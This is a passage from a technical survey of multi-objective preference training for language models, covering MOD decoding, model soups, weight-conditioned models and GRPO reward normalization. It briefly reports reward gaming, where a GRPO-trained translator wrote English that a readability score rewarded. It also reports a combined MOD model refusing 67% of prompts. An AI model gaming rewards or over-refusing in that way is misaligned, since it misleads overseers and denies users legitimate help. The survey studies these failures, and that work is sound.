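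Chan and colleagues found this effect in GPT-2. They combined its predictions for "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", aiming to get the names of physicists who were also authors. The token rule gave too much probability to "a great guy", which begins with words that suit both prompts, and too little to "Carl Sagan". They also compared each method's scores for 200 completions with GPT-2's probabilities after "My favorite physicist and author is". The correlation was 0.96 for the whole-response product and 0.09 for the token rule.

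Their remedy, sequential Monte Carlo, extends several partial responses at once. It lowers the weight of a partial response when the models give high probability to different next tokens, and periodically replaces low-weight responses with copies of higher-weight ones. As the number of partial responses grows, the results converge to the exact product. On tasks such as writing database queries and sorting words, closer approximations to the product were mostly associated with higher accuracy. These tasks have right answers, so they don't show how much the correction would help when objectives conflict.

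MOD departs further from the optimal policy by always taking the highest-scoring token. Shi and colleagues justify looking for a single best response by proving that, among all responses whose weighted reward reaches some threshold, the reference model gives the highest probability to the one with the highest product. Greedy search may miss that response. Always picking the most likely response also turns gradual changes in probability into sudden changes in output. In the three-response example, C leads B by only about 0.2 percentage points at equal weights, so such a method would return C every time, and a small shift towards brevity would make it return B every time.

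In practice, specialists are also never trained perfectly. Shi and colleagues prove that small errors in them cause only a small loss if the models stay close to the reference model. If every model's log-probability for every response is within *L* of its ideal value, the combined policy's shortfall in reward minus penalty is at most $2\beta e^{C}L$, where *C* limits the models' KL distance from the reference model. The factor $e^C$ is unnecessary, because such errors change the logarithms of the product and its normalizing constant by at most *L* each, so the shortfall is at most $2\beta L$.

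Even so, the guarantee is weak for long answers because *L* must cover the worst response, and an error of 0.01 per token in the same direction adds up to 2 over 200 tokens. The bound also applies only to the whole-response product, so it doesn't cover the loss from using the token rule instead.

### How MOD performed

Shi and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B models for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. In the most quoted result, MOD's weighted score was 12.8% higher than a rewarded soup's when the objectives had equal weights. The table compares the two methods at six of the ten mixtures. Its last column shows the expected score from sending each prompt to one of the specialists at random, in proportion to the objective weights.

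| Objective weights (helpfulness, harmlessness, humour) | MOD | Rewarded soup | Random routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | 1.14 | 1.06 | 0.99 |
| (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Equal weights | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 1.19 | 1.27 | 1.06 |

The 12.8% gain comes from comparing scores of 0.44 and 0.39, but the percentage means little because these scores have no natural zero. Adding 1 to every reward would leave the models' ranking unchanged and shrink the gain to 3.6%. MOD beat the soups at seven of the ten mixtures and lost at the three at the bottom of the table, all of which gave helpfulness a weight of at least 0.4. The soups already favoured helpfulness, which may have helped them at those three mixtures.

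MOD generally beat MORLHF on Reddit summaries but did worse at balancing harmlessness against humour. Both methods aim for the same optimal policy, so imperfect specialist models and the token-by-token approximation probably caused the worse result.

An experiment in the appendix is more relevant to coherence and verbosity. Shi and colleagues used DPO to train three Mistral-7B models on HelpSteer, one each for helpfulness, complexity and verbosity. They stopped training early to test MOD on imperfect models, then combined the three with equal weights. A reward model scored answers to 200 prompts. None of the models was trained for coherence, so the coherence score shows a side effect.

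| Model | Helpfulness | Coherence | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for helpfulness | 66.7 | 75.8 | 44.4 |
| Trained for complexity | 65.5 | 75.2 | 44.9 |
| Trained for verbosity | 63.1 | 73.3 | 44.9 |
| Rewarded soup | 65.9 | 75.3 | 41.9 |
| MOD | 67.3 | 76.0 | 45.6 |

MOD scored higher than every specialist on all three scales, and including the verbosity model did not lower coherence. MOD scored only slightly higher than the soup on coherence, and this lead did not persist when other penalties replaced the KL penalty. With one of them, the soup scored 73.4 on coherence and MOD scored 72.1.

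The more consistent difference is in verbosity, where a higher score means longer answers, so the soup's lower score is an advantage for someone who wants short ones. MOD's formula also accepts negative weights, so a developer could try to shorten answers by giving the verbosity model a negative weight. However, a negative weight on harmlessness produces a harmful model in the same way.

MOD can also combine models whose parameters cannot be averaged because the models differ in size. Shi and colleagues mixed two 13-billion-parameter chat models with a 7-billion-parameter coding model. With three quarters of the weight on the coding model, the mixture scored 45% on a programming test and 44% on school mathematics, compared with 42% and 33% for the coding model alone. With equal weights, the programming score dropped to 22%, lower than any of the three models scored alone.

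Later comparisons by other teams are less favourable to MOD. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Merge and Guide*, tested it on three pairs of objectives and found that rewarded soups had a larger hypervolume on two of them. MOD did respond reliably to the objective weights, with each score moving in the same direction as its weight in at least 98% of comparisons between two settings.

*Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar et al., 2026) reports a much worse result for MOD with Qwen2.5-7B and the objectives of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. MOD refused 67% of prompts, compared with 30% for the unmodified model, and changing the weights barely affected the balance between objectives. But the combination rule cannot fully explain this result. When all the weight is on helpfulness, MOD and a rewarded soup both reduce to the helpfulness specialist and should score the same, yet MOD's combined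 score for quality, safety and honesty was 0.49 and the soup's was 0.69. The two methods must have differed in some other way, such as their decoding settings or the specialists they used.

An objective whose scores vary little can lose influence here too, as happened with the coherence grades. Karmakar and colleagues measured this effect in their own method, which also adds up weighted scores from separately trained models. The harmlessness scores varied about six times as much as the honesty scores, so with equal weights and no correction, honesty would have only 9% of the influence. MOD adds up logits without correcting for such differences, so equal weights don't guarantee equal influence in MOD either.

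### Guiding a merged model

*Merge and Guide*, by the team behind Bone Soup, combines parameter averaging with control over each token. The authors argue that guidance during generation can only reweight the tokens that the underlying model already considers likely, so one fixed model cannot suit every balance of objectives. Their method adapts both the model and its guide to the requested *w*:

1. Train models on mixed rewards and average them for the requested *w*, as in Bone Soup. The result is the base model.
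2. Prepare a value model for each objective, which scores every possible next token by how well the finished response is likely to do.
3. Average the parameters of the value models into a single guide *V*.
4. At each step, choose the token with the highest value of

$$\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\,\exp\!\big(\gamma\,V(x, y_{<t})[y_t]\big)$$

The guidance strength γ is chosen on validation data. An explicit value model is a separate network trained to predict the reward of the complete response. Training it took about 22 GPU hours per objective. An implicit value model needs no extra training because it uses the log-probability ratio between a model from step 1 and the reference model. The paper also tests a version that skips step 3 and adds up the separate value models' scores.

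The table shows the hypervolumes for LLaMA-2-7B:

| Method | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Helpfulness and humour | Faithfulness and preference (summaries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOD | 6.22 | 8.22 | 2.02 |
| Rewarded soup | 6.05 | 8.54 | 2.05 |
| Bone Soup (no guide) | 6.87 | 9.46 | 2.56 |
| Separate explicit guides | 7.18 | 10.95 | 2.58 |
| Merged explicit guide | 7.04 | 10.09 | 2.50 |
| Merged implicit guide | 7.17 | 9.65 | 2.72 |

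Xie and colleagues highlight gains of 15.3% over MOD on the first pair and 28.3% over rewarded soups on the second. Much of this comes from Bone Soup, and adding the separate explicit guides to it improved results by 4.4% and 15.8%. On summaries, the merged explicit guide made the result slightly worse. Merging the explicit guides reduced the hypervolume by about 2% on the first pair but 8% on the second. With merged guides, generation needs only one value model and took roughly as long as with MOD.

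Some of the gain from guidance may come from optimizing the rewards harder. Suppose the base model were exactly $\pi_w$ and the implicit guide were the log-ratio of $\pi_w$ to the reference model. The rule would then multiply the reference probability by $\exp((1+\gamma)\,r_w/\beta)$, which gives the optimal policy for a KL penalty weaker by a factor of 1 + γ. The comparison doesn't hold the distance from the reference model fixed, so it can't separate the effect of better guidance from that of a weaker penalty. GPT-4, which was not used in training, compared each of the merged explicit version and a rewarded soup with the model before reinforcement learning. The merged version had the better combination of win rates across most of the range, so the improvement is not limited to the reward models' scores.

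## One model that takes the objective weights as an input

Rewarded soups and MOD produce intermediate balances by combining specialist models that were not trained on those balances. A weight-conditioned model trains on them directly, taking the objective weights *w* as input along with the prompt. One training run therefore covers the whole range, and a user can change the balance later by changing *w*.

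### How one run covers the range

Most of these methods repeat the same loop:

1. Draw objective weights *w* at random.
2. Feed *w* to the model along with a prompt, and let it generate a response.
3. Score the response on every objective and combine the scores using the same *w*.
4. Update the parameters and return to step 1.

Training then maximizes an average over all the weights it draws, usually minus a KL penalty:

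$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{w\sim p}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,w)}\Big[\sum_i w_i\,r_i(x,y)\Big]$$

Here *p* is the distribution from which *w* is drawn. If the model could behave completely differently for each *w*, the choice of *p* would hardly matter, because the average is highest when every *w* gets its own best policy. *Panacea* proves that one such model recovers the whole front, assuming that the model can reach the maximum for every *w* and that its policies can represent every distribution over responses. The paper calls these assumptions easy to satisfy, but the first already contains most of the conclusion, and a small adapter meets neither exactly.

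At the other extreme, a model might ignore *w*. Lee and colleagues show that its best policy is then the one that is optimal for the average *w* in training. In the earlier example with three responses, a user who put all the weight on safety would get the equal-weights policy, which gives the harmful answer 20% of the time instead of 5%. Real models fall between these extremes, so the way *w* enters the model and the choice of *p* both matter.

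### Numbers in the prompt

The simplest way to feed in a preference is to write it into the prompt. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, write target scores there instead of objective weights, and need only supervised fine-tuning:

1. Score every response in a dataset with each reward model. Rescale each reward to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. Add the scores to the prompt, rounded to one decimal place, and train the model to reproduce the response. Bad responses stay in the data, because they show what low scores look like.
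3. Ask the model for scores near the Pareto front, with the maximum on every objective except one and a random value on that one. Score the new responses, discard those below a threshold on every objective, and train again.
4. When a user supplies *w*, convert it into target scores and put those in the prompt.

Step 3 is necessary because few responses in the original data score well on both objectives. In step 4, the target for an objective is its maximum score if its weight is at least 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of objectives. Smaller weights get proportionally lower targets. With *w* = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the targets are the maximum for the first objective, 90% of the way up the range for the second and 30% for the third.

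Equal weights therefore amount to requesting the maximum score on every objective, which may be impossible. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, raise this objection to SteerLM, an earlier method that also uses target scores. For example, a user might request a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* with a helpfulness of 10 and a verbosity of 1. If no such summary exists, the model behaves unpredictably.

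Their own method, Directional Preference Alignment, puts a direction in the system prompt instead. A direction is a list of numbers whose squares sum to 1, and unlike objective weights, the numbers can be negative. The direction (0.8, −0.6) rewards helpfulness and penalizes verbosity. Suppose a long answer scores 75 for helpfulness and 60 for verbosity, and a shorter one scores 68 and 40. Their totals are 0.8 × 75 − 0.6 × 60 = 24 and 0.8 × 68 − 0.6 × 40 = 30.4, so the shorter answer wins. With the direction (1, 0), the longer one would win. Some response always has the highest total, so a direction never sets an impossible target.

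Wang and colleagues drew five directions for each prompt, generated 16 responses for each direction and fine-tuned the model on the best one. They repeated this four times with Mistral-7B. By their reward model's scores, each round improved the whole front, and the final model dominated both SteerLM and a model trained with DPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, it still beat SteerLM but was only competitive with DPO, so some of the gain was specific to the reward model.

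### Weights inside the adapter

A model that receives the objective weights as text must learn how the numbers should change its answers. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with conditioning in parameter space, where the objective weights alter the network itself. One such method, conditional language policy (CLP), injects these weights into the attention layers.

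*Panacea* places them inside a variant of LoRA. For each large parameter matrix $W_0$, the adapter is a sum of simple one-dimensional changes, each with its own strength:

$$W(w) = W_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{k}\sigma_j\,u_jv_j^\top + s\sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i\,u_{k+i}v_{k+i}^\top$$

The first sum is the same for all objective weights. In the second, each objective has its own change, whose strength is its objective weight times a learned factor *s*. This factor is needed because the learned strengths $\sigma_j$ are usually between 0.00001 and 0.01, far smaller than typical objective weights. Each training batch uses a random *w* and combines the objectives with either a weighted sum or Chebyshev scalarization. The paper reports experiments with up to ten objectives.

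Since the objective weights sum to 1, $W(w)$ is exactly the weighted average of the *M* models at the corners, where one objective has all the weight. Panacea is therefore a kind of model soup, but its models are trained together so that their averages work well.

*Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026) gives each objective a full LoRA adapter. Its method, LambdaMix, mixes the adapters according to the objective weights *w*, generates a group of responses to each prompt and standardizes each reward within the group. It then weights the standardized rewards by the same *w* and updates the adapters. On Qwen3.5-9B, changing the adapter mixture and the reward weights together gave a larger hypervolume and a wider range of scores than changing either alone.

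Standardizing keeps a reward with a large scale from dominating, but it also changes the objective. If all the responses to a prompt are almost equally safe, their tiny differences in safety count as much as large differences on another prompt.

### COS-DPO and the learned prefix

*COS-DPO* (Ren, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) brings the same idea to DPO. Its authors, from Stanford and Amazon, wanted to adapt product-search rankings to different priorities without retraining, and designed the method for both ranking and language models. The loss is

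$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{w\sim\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\Big[\sum_j w_j\,\mathcal{L}^{(j)}_{\mathrm{DPO}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,w);\,\beta_j\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{L}^{(j)}_{\mathrm{DPO}}$ is the DPO loss on the comparisons for objective *j*. Dir(α) is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to draw random non-negative numbers that sum to 1. It has one setting, α, per objective. If every α is 1, all weightings are equally likely. Smaller values favour the corners, and larger equal values favour the centre. The algorithm is short:

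1. Draw one *w* from Dir(α).
2. Feed *w* to the model and compute its probabilities for the better and worse responses in a batch of comparisons.
3. Compute the DPO loss for each objective, add up the losses using the same *w*, and update the parameters.
4. Repeat until training ends. Afterwards, supply any *w* as an input.

Each step costs about as much as a step of training for a single objective, although the model may need somewhat more steps.

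COS-DPO averages DPO losses instead of rewards, like the loss weighting that Zhou and colleagues compared with MODPO, so even a perfectly trained COS-DPO model would not reproduce $\pi_w$.

For language models, Ren and colleagues feed in *w* using a method they call Hyper Prompt Tuning. Small networks turn *w* into two thin matrices, and the product of these matrices is a mask that multiplies a block of eight learned vectors entry by entry. The model receives the resulting vectors before the prompt, like the embeddings of eight extra tokens. This prefix can represent any *w* without writing its numbers as text, and the rest of the network keeps its structure.

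The method also lets a developer imitate a different β after training. Let $s_0$ and $s_\beta$ be the scores (for a language model, log-probabilities up to a constant) that the reference model and the trained model give to a response. The scores for a penalty *c* times as strong are

$$s_{c\beta} = \Big(1-\frac1c\Big)s_0 + \frac1c\,s_\beta$$

This works because the loss depends on the trained model only through $\beta(s-s_0)$. Multiplying β by *c* and dividing the change $s-s_0$ by *c* leaves the loss unchanged, so the optimal change for *c*β is the optimal change for β divided by *c*.

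In the earlier example with two equally likely responses, setting *c* = 0.25 raises the 73% obtained with β = 1 to 98%, the same as training with β = 0.25.

The rule is exact for scores of whole responses. Applying it to one token at a time would be an approximation, as in MOD, and would require running the reference model too. With *c* below 1, the rule also magnifies any errors in the trained model. Ren and colleagues tested the rule only on web-page ranking, where models trained with β from 0.8 to 1.2 gave roughly matching fronts after rescaling to β = 1. A second version of the method takes a separate β for each objective as an input, and they tested that only on ranking too.

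The language-model experiment is much narrower than the paper's stated motivation. The introduction names safety, verbosity and coherence as objectives, and the diagram of the prefix shows weights for quality, safety and verbosity. The experiment uses only the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons in PKU-SafeRLHF, with GPT-2 and a reproduction of Alpaca-7B. It measures cross-entropy on held-out comparisons, which reflects how well the model's probabilities agree with the annotators' choices. It doesn't score generated text, so it can't show whether the answers became safer, shorter or less coherent as *w* changed.

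The measured improvement is also small. If the cross-entropy is the DPO loss, as the equations suggest, the reference model would have a loss of 0.69 on both objectives before any fine-tuning. That single point would have a hypervolume of 0.166, while COS-DPO reaches 0.194 on GPT-2 and 0.169 on Alpaca.

### Updates that add up

COS-DPO rescales outputs, where the effect of combining two models is easy to predict. *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Erdogan, 2026) tries to make combining parameters as predictable. The method uses DPO to train one update for helpfulness and another for verbosity, then adds them in any proportion. It is closer to a rewarded soup than to a weight-conditioned model, since it does not train on intermediate balances of the two objectives.

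During training, it replaces the network with a linear approximation around the original parameters $\theta_0$:

$$f(x;\theta_0+\tau) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + J(x)\,\tau$$

*J* describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the parameters. In this approximation, the effects of two updates add up, so averaging the parameters gives the same logits as MOD if the mixing coefficients sum to 1.

Erdogan tested the method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, aiming for high helpfulness and low verbosity. A reward model scored answers to 100 prompts. Each pair of scores in the table lists helpfulness first.

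| Coefficients (helpfulness, verbosity) | Ordinary DPO updates | Tangent-space updates |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 51.3, 49.5 | 51.8, 55.1 |
| (1, 1) | 50.9, 50.1 | 56.6, 59.7 |
| (1, 2) | 39.2, 24.4 | 55.8, 51.7 |
| (1, 3) | 33.3, 12.0 | 51.7, 37.1 |
| (1, 5) | 33.1, 10.0 | 44.7, 20.6 |

The tangent-space updates lose helpfulness more gradually than the ordinary updates. With a verbosity coefficient of 4.5, they scored 46.6 for helpfulness and 24.3 for verbosity, while the ordinary updates scored only 39.2 for helpfulness at the same verbosity. But raising the coefficient from 0 to 1 made the answers more verbose, and only larger values made them shorter.

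The measurements are also noisy. In another sweep, the tangent-space model at (1, 1) scored 51.7 and 55.0, about five points lower on both scales. Erdogan notes that the method did not reach the part of the front with the lowest verbosity, and that it needs testing on larger models and with more than two objectives.

### Which weights to train on

When a model can't give every *w* its own best policy, it does better on the weights it sees more often. The earlier toy model with two parameters shows how much this can matter. Suppose its parameters must lie on a straight line as *w* changes, as in Panacea, and training finds the best line for a given Dirichlet distribution. Calculating that line for three values of α gives:

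| Training | Draws in which one objective has more than 0.9 of the weight | Score on each reward, equal weights | $R_1$ with all the weight on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = (0.5, 0.5) | 41% | −0.87 | −0.11 |
| α = (1, 1) | 20% | −0.83 | −0.17 |
| α = (5, 5) | 0.2% | −0.80 | −0.25 |
| Ordinary soup of two specialists | – | −1.25 | 0 |
| Best possible | – | −0.80 | 0 |

All three lines are much better than the soup in the middle of the weight range, but worse at the ends. Concentrating training on the middle makes the ends worse still. Extreme weights become even rarer with more objectives. If the objectives are safety, coherence and brevity, and all weightings are equally likely, safety gets more than 0.9 of the weight in only 1% of draws.

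To train Directional Preference Alignment models, Wang and colleagues sample weights for helpfulness and verbosity only between (1, 0) and (0.71, −0.71), because more helpful responses already tend to be more verbose. A user who wanted to put brevity first might enter (0.6, −0.8), which is outside that range.

Experiments with real models confirm that the distribution matters, but the best choice varies. On PKU-SafeRLHF, Ren and colleagues found that a smaller α gave a more complete front. On HH-RLHF, Lee and colleagues compared the same three distributions as in the table. The one concentrated in the middle worked best for harmlessness and helpfulness but worst for humour and helpfulness.

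Lee and colleagues' method, MAESTRO, therefore changes the distribution during training. They show why an average can neglect difficult weights. Suppose 10% of the draws are difficult, and an update raises the score by one point on the other 90% while lowering it by one point on those 10%. The average rises by 0.8 points, so training accepts the update even though the worst result gets worse. MAESTRO instead solves

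$$\max_\theta\;\min_\alpha\;\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\big[J_w(\pi_\theta)\big]$$

where $J_w$ is the expected weighted reward when the model receives *w*. It alternates between two kinds of update:

1. Draw eight weightings from the current Dirichlet distribution, and generate and score a response for each. To keep the units from mattering, replace each reward with a smoothed rank within the batch. Then shift α towards the weightings with the lowest totals.
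2. Draw 64 weightings from the new distribution, write them into the prompts as percentages and update the policy with PPO.

The Dirichlet distribution spreads training over a neighbourhood of weights. If the method always chose the single worst *w*, its target could jump from one update to the next.

Lee and colleagues looked for the *w* that gave each LLaMA-2-7B model its lowest weighted reward on BeaverTails, with harmlessness and helpfulness as the objectives. The lowest reward was 0.76 for MAESTRO, 0.41 for Bone Soup (without its final extrapolation), 0.32 for Panacea and 0.02 for Rewards-in-Context. MAESTRO also had the highest minimum when the objectives were humour and helpfulness, but Bone Soup had a higher minimum than MAESTRO on summaries.

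The weighted reward can be low at some weights even when the model needs no more training there. When objectives conflict, even the best possible policy has a lower total at balanced weights than at the extremes. In the earlier choice between a refusal scoring (1, 0) and a full answer scoring (0, 1), the best total is 1 when all the weight is on one objective but 0.5 when the weights are equal. An adversary that selects weights with low totals will therefore tend to select balanced ones, even if the policy there is already optimal. Measuring the shortfall from the best attainable total would fix this, but it requires training a separate model for each *w*, which these methods are meant to avoid.

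### Testing whether the model follows its weights

A model can have a good Pareto front even if it ignores the objective weights it is given. A model that scored (0.9, 0.9) for all weights would have a hypervolume of 0.81, measured from (0, 0). One that moved from (1, 0.3) through (0.6, 0.6) to (0.3, 1) as the weights changed would have only 0.60, although only this model offers a choice of trade-offs. Lee and colleagues point out that a small gap between the best-served and worst-served weights can mislead in the same way.

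Karouzos and Aletras measure control more directly. They try eleven evenly spaced weightings and record each objective's span, which is the difference between its highest and lowest average score. They also count reversals, where an objective's score falls although its weight has risen. These are their results for Qwen3.5-9B trained on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts:

| Measure | LambdaMix | Weights in the prompt |
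|---|---|---|
| Span, helpfulness | 1.931 | 0.300 |
| Span, harmlessness | 1.982 | 0.379 |
| Reversals, helpfulness | 1 | 3 |
| Reversals, harmlessness | 0 | 2 |
| Settings that no other setting of the same model dominates | 10 of 11 | 5 of 11 |

The model with weights in its prompt barely changed its behaviour, and about half of the ten steps in *w* moved at least one score the wrong way. Yet it had the widest span of the four conditioned methods compared with LambdaMix on this model. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, LambdaMix led by less, with spans of 0.787 and 0.319. The method from *One Model for All* (2026), which explicitly ties the rewards to the requested weights, came second with spans of 0.577 and 0.296.

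With equal weights, LambdaMix also beat every specialist on both objectives, including those trained for only one. Those specialists had either not finished learning or stayed closer to the reference model, so the comparison may partly reflect how fast each method learns.

MAESTRO's results show that text in the prompt can work much better than this. The two papers used different models and training algorithms, so comparing them doesn't show which way of feeding in the weights is better. The training clearly matters. When Lee and colleagues reimplemented MO-ODPO, an earlier method that also writes weights into the prompt but trains with DPO, its front stayed collapsed even after several epochs. DPO needs the starting model to produce responses that differ on both objectives, because otherwise changing *w* never changes which response counts as better.

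Lee and colleagues also tested whether their model could use weights for an objective it had not been trained on. They took a policy trained on harmlessness and helpfulness and changed only the prompt, asking for humour and helpfulness. They did the reverse with a policy trained on humour and helpfulness. The trained policies covered four to five times the range of the base model with the same prompts.

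How much control a user appears to have also depends on which reward models score the answers. When Lee and colleagues rescored existing answers with reward models not used in training, MAESTRO stayed ahead, but the Pareto front of Rewards-in-Context fell far behind the others. Rewards-in-Context learns to reproduce the scores of particular reward models, so an answer may get the requested score without having the quality that the score is meant to measure.

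A proper test of rare weights would leave part of the weight range out of training and check whether the scores still move in the right direction there. Averages over many prompts are not enough for safety, because average scores can change smoothly with *w* even if a high safety weight has no effect on the model's answers to a few dangerous requests.

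## Keeping one objective from overriding another during training

Objective weights are meant to set how much each goal counts during training, but other factors also affect this. A reward whose scores vary widely can outweigh one with a narrower range, and an update that helps one objective can undo progress on another. Even when training follows the weights exactly, a weighted sum lets a harmful answer offset its low safety score by being coherent and short. Researchers have tried rescaling the rewards, changing the direction of each update and replacing the weight on safety with a limit on harm.

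### Rewards on different scales

Much recent work replaces PPO with a cheaper relative, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). PPO trains an extra network to predict how well a response should do. GRPO instead compares several responses to the same prompt:

1. Generate a group of responses, and add up the rewards of each response *j* to get a total $R_j$.
2. Compute each response's advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

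$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

3. Make the tokens of responses with positive advantages more likely and those of responses with negative advantages less likely, while limiting the size of each update as PPO does.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that dividing by the standard deviation can hide how many goals a response meets. Suppose there are two goals, each worth 1 point, and two responses to a prompt. If one response meets neither goal and the other meets one, the totals are 0 and 1. Their standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the second response meets both goals, the totals are 0 and 2, but the standard deviation also doubles. The advantages therefore stay the same, and the model gets no stronger a training signal for meeting two goals than for meeting one.

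Their method, GDPO, normalizes each reward separately before adding them up:

$$A_j = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{r_{ij} - \mathrm{mean}(r_i)}{\mathrm{std}(r_i)}$$

It then rescales the results across the whole batch so that adding rewards doesn't make the updates larger. Before this rescaling, if each reward has a weight of 1, meeting one goal gives an advantage of 0.71 and meeting both gives 1.41.

GDPO does not resolve a direct conflict between goals. Suppose two of three responses meet only the first goal and the other meets only the second. With equal weights, all three have a total reward of 1, so GRPO gets no training signal from the group. GDPO gets none either, because the normalized values of the two rewards cancel exactly when it adds them. Liu and colleagues present this as a case where GDPO keeps a signal, because each reward's normalized values are non-zero on their own. Unequal weights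 would break the tie under either method.

Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation also keeps (0, 1) and (0, 2) distinct. Liu and colleagues tried this when training Qwen2.5-1.5B to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for the required format. The resulting model never produced the right format, while the models trained with standard GRPO and GDPO did so 76% and 81% of the time. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, which may explain why the model didn't learn the format.

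Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) address this problem of scale in *MO-GRPO*. They prove that when rewards are uncorrelated, each reward's correlation with GRPO's advantage equals its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so training mostly follows the second reward. MO-GRPO normalizes each reward separately, as GDPO does, which makes both correlations 0.71.

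MO-GRPO was tested against GRPO by training Llama-3.2-3B to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90, while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The GRPO-trained model sometimes wrote English instead, which the readability formula scored highly. MO-GRPO improved both scores slightly, to 0.69 for readability and 0.66 for accuracy. An AI judge preferred its translations to those of the original model 69% of the time, compared with 36% for GRPO's.

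The same failure occurred with Chinese, where 69% of outputs were in the wrong language with GRPO and 6% with MO-GRPO. When Ichihara and colleagues penalized outputs in the wrong language, these shares fell to 1.2% and 0.6%, and the two methods had similar win rates against the original model, at 71.5% and 74%. Normalization had limited the damage from a flawed reward, but fixing the reward removed most of the difference between the methods.

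Their test with a length reward is less conclusive. They combined a general reward model, which favours long answers, with a reward for staying close to the length of a reference answer. For Llama, GRPO raised the general reward from 5.26 to 5.56 and lowered the length reward from 0.42 to 0.37. MO-GRPO left both almost unchanged, at 5.28 and 0.42. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome when two rewards oppose each other, but a method that taught the model nothing would produce the same numbers.

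GDPO's results with a length reward are clearer. Liu and colleagues trained reasoning models on mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct final answer and one for using at most 4,000 tokens. The table shows how DeepSeek-R1-7B did on AIME, a difficult competition:

| Training | Correct answers | Responses over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
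| GRPO, length reward only for correct answers | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward only for correct answers | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the ordinary length reward, GDPO lost less accuracy than GRPO and exceeded the limit less often. On the four other benchmarks, the two methods' accuracy differed by less than one percentage point.

Changing the objective weights had surprisingly little effect. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME responses by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly loosened the limit. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which can cancel a weight completely. If every response to a hard problem is wrong, only the length reward varies, and a weight of 0.25 gives the same advantages as a weight of 1. This can't be the whole explanation, because GDPO applies the weights after the division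 and was just as insensitive to them. Liu and colleagues argue that staying short is much easier than being right, so the model learns it first almost regardless of the weight.

They therefore gave the length reward only to correct answers, as in the last two rows of the table. With GDPO, accuracy rose above the original model's, but more responses exceeded the length limit. Lowering the weight on length now loosened the limit steadily, so the weight could again be used to control how strictly the limit applied.

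Like LambdaMix, GDPO magnifies tiny differences by normalizing every reward separately. He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, point out that once nearly all responses earn full marks on a reward, the remaining differences are mostly noise. SAW therefore weights each reward by its standard deviation divided by its mean, calculated over the batch. On Reddit summaries, adding this weighting to GDPO raised quality from 9.10 to 9.35 out of 10, while conciseness stayed almost the same, at 9.70 and 9.72. In their tool-calling experiments, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model (33.8% against 32.6%) but less accurate with a 3-billion-parameter one (35.6% against 36.3%).

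Treating a small spread as a lack of information is risky for safety. Suppose 98% of responses are safe and score 1, and the rest score 0. SAW's ratio is then 0.14 for safety, compared with 1 for a brevity reward that half the responses earn. Safety would get only about 13% of the total weight, even though the rare failures are what training should correct. GDPO tends to give rare failures more weight instead. In a group of 16 responses with one unsafe response, that response gets a safety advantage of −3.75, while a response that misses a brevity reward earned by half the group gets a brevity advantage of only −0.97. To protect safety, a developer can multiply SAW's weights by fixed priorities. Ichihara and colleagues also warn that equal weighting after normalization may not suit goals of unequal importance, such as safety and style.

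### Conflicting gradients

Even when rewards are well scaled, increasing two of them can require opposite changes to the parameters. An objective's gradient *g* is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises its score fastest. If training moves the parameters a small step in a direction *d*, the score changes in proportion to the inner product $g \cdot d$, so it falls when the product is negative.

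Consider a model with only two parameters, where the gradient is (1, 0) for style and (−0.6, 0.8) for safety. With weights of 0.9 on style and 0.1 on safety, the weighted sum moves the parameters in the direction

$$0.9\,(1, 0) + 0.1\,(-0.6, 0.8) = (0.84, 0.08)$$

The effect on safety is −0.6 × 0.84 + 0.8 × 0.08 = −0.44, so this update makes the model less safe. The equally weighted average of the two gradients is (0.2, 0.4), and moving in that direction raises both scores at a rate of 0.2.

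The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) looks for such a direction at every step. Among all weighted averages of the gradients, it chooses the shortest:

$$\min_{\alpha}\Big\|\sum_i \alpha_i\,g_i\Big\|^2, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0,\quad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

In the example, the shortest average is (0.2, 0.4). If the shortest average has length zero, the model has reached a Pareto stationary point. Otherwise, a small enough step in that average's direction improves every objective.

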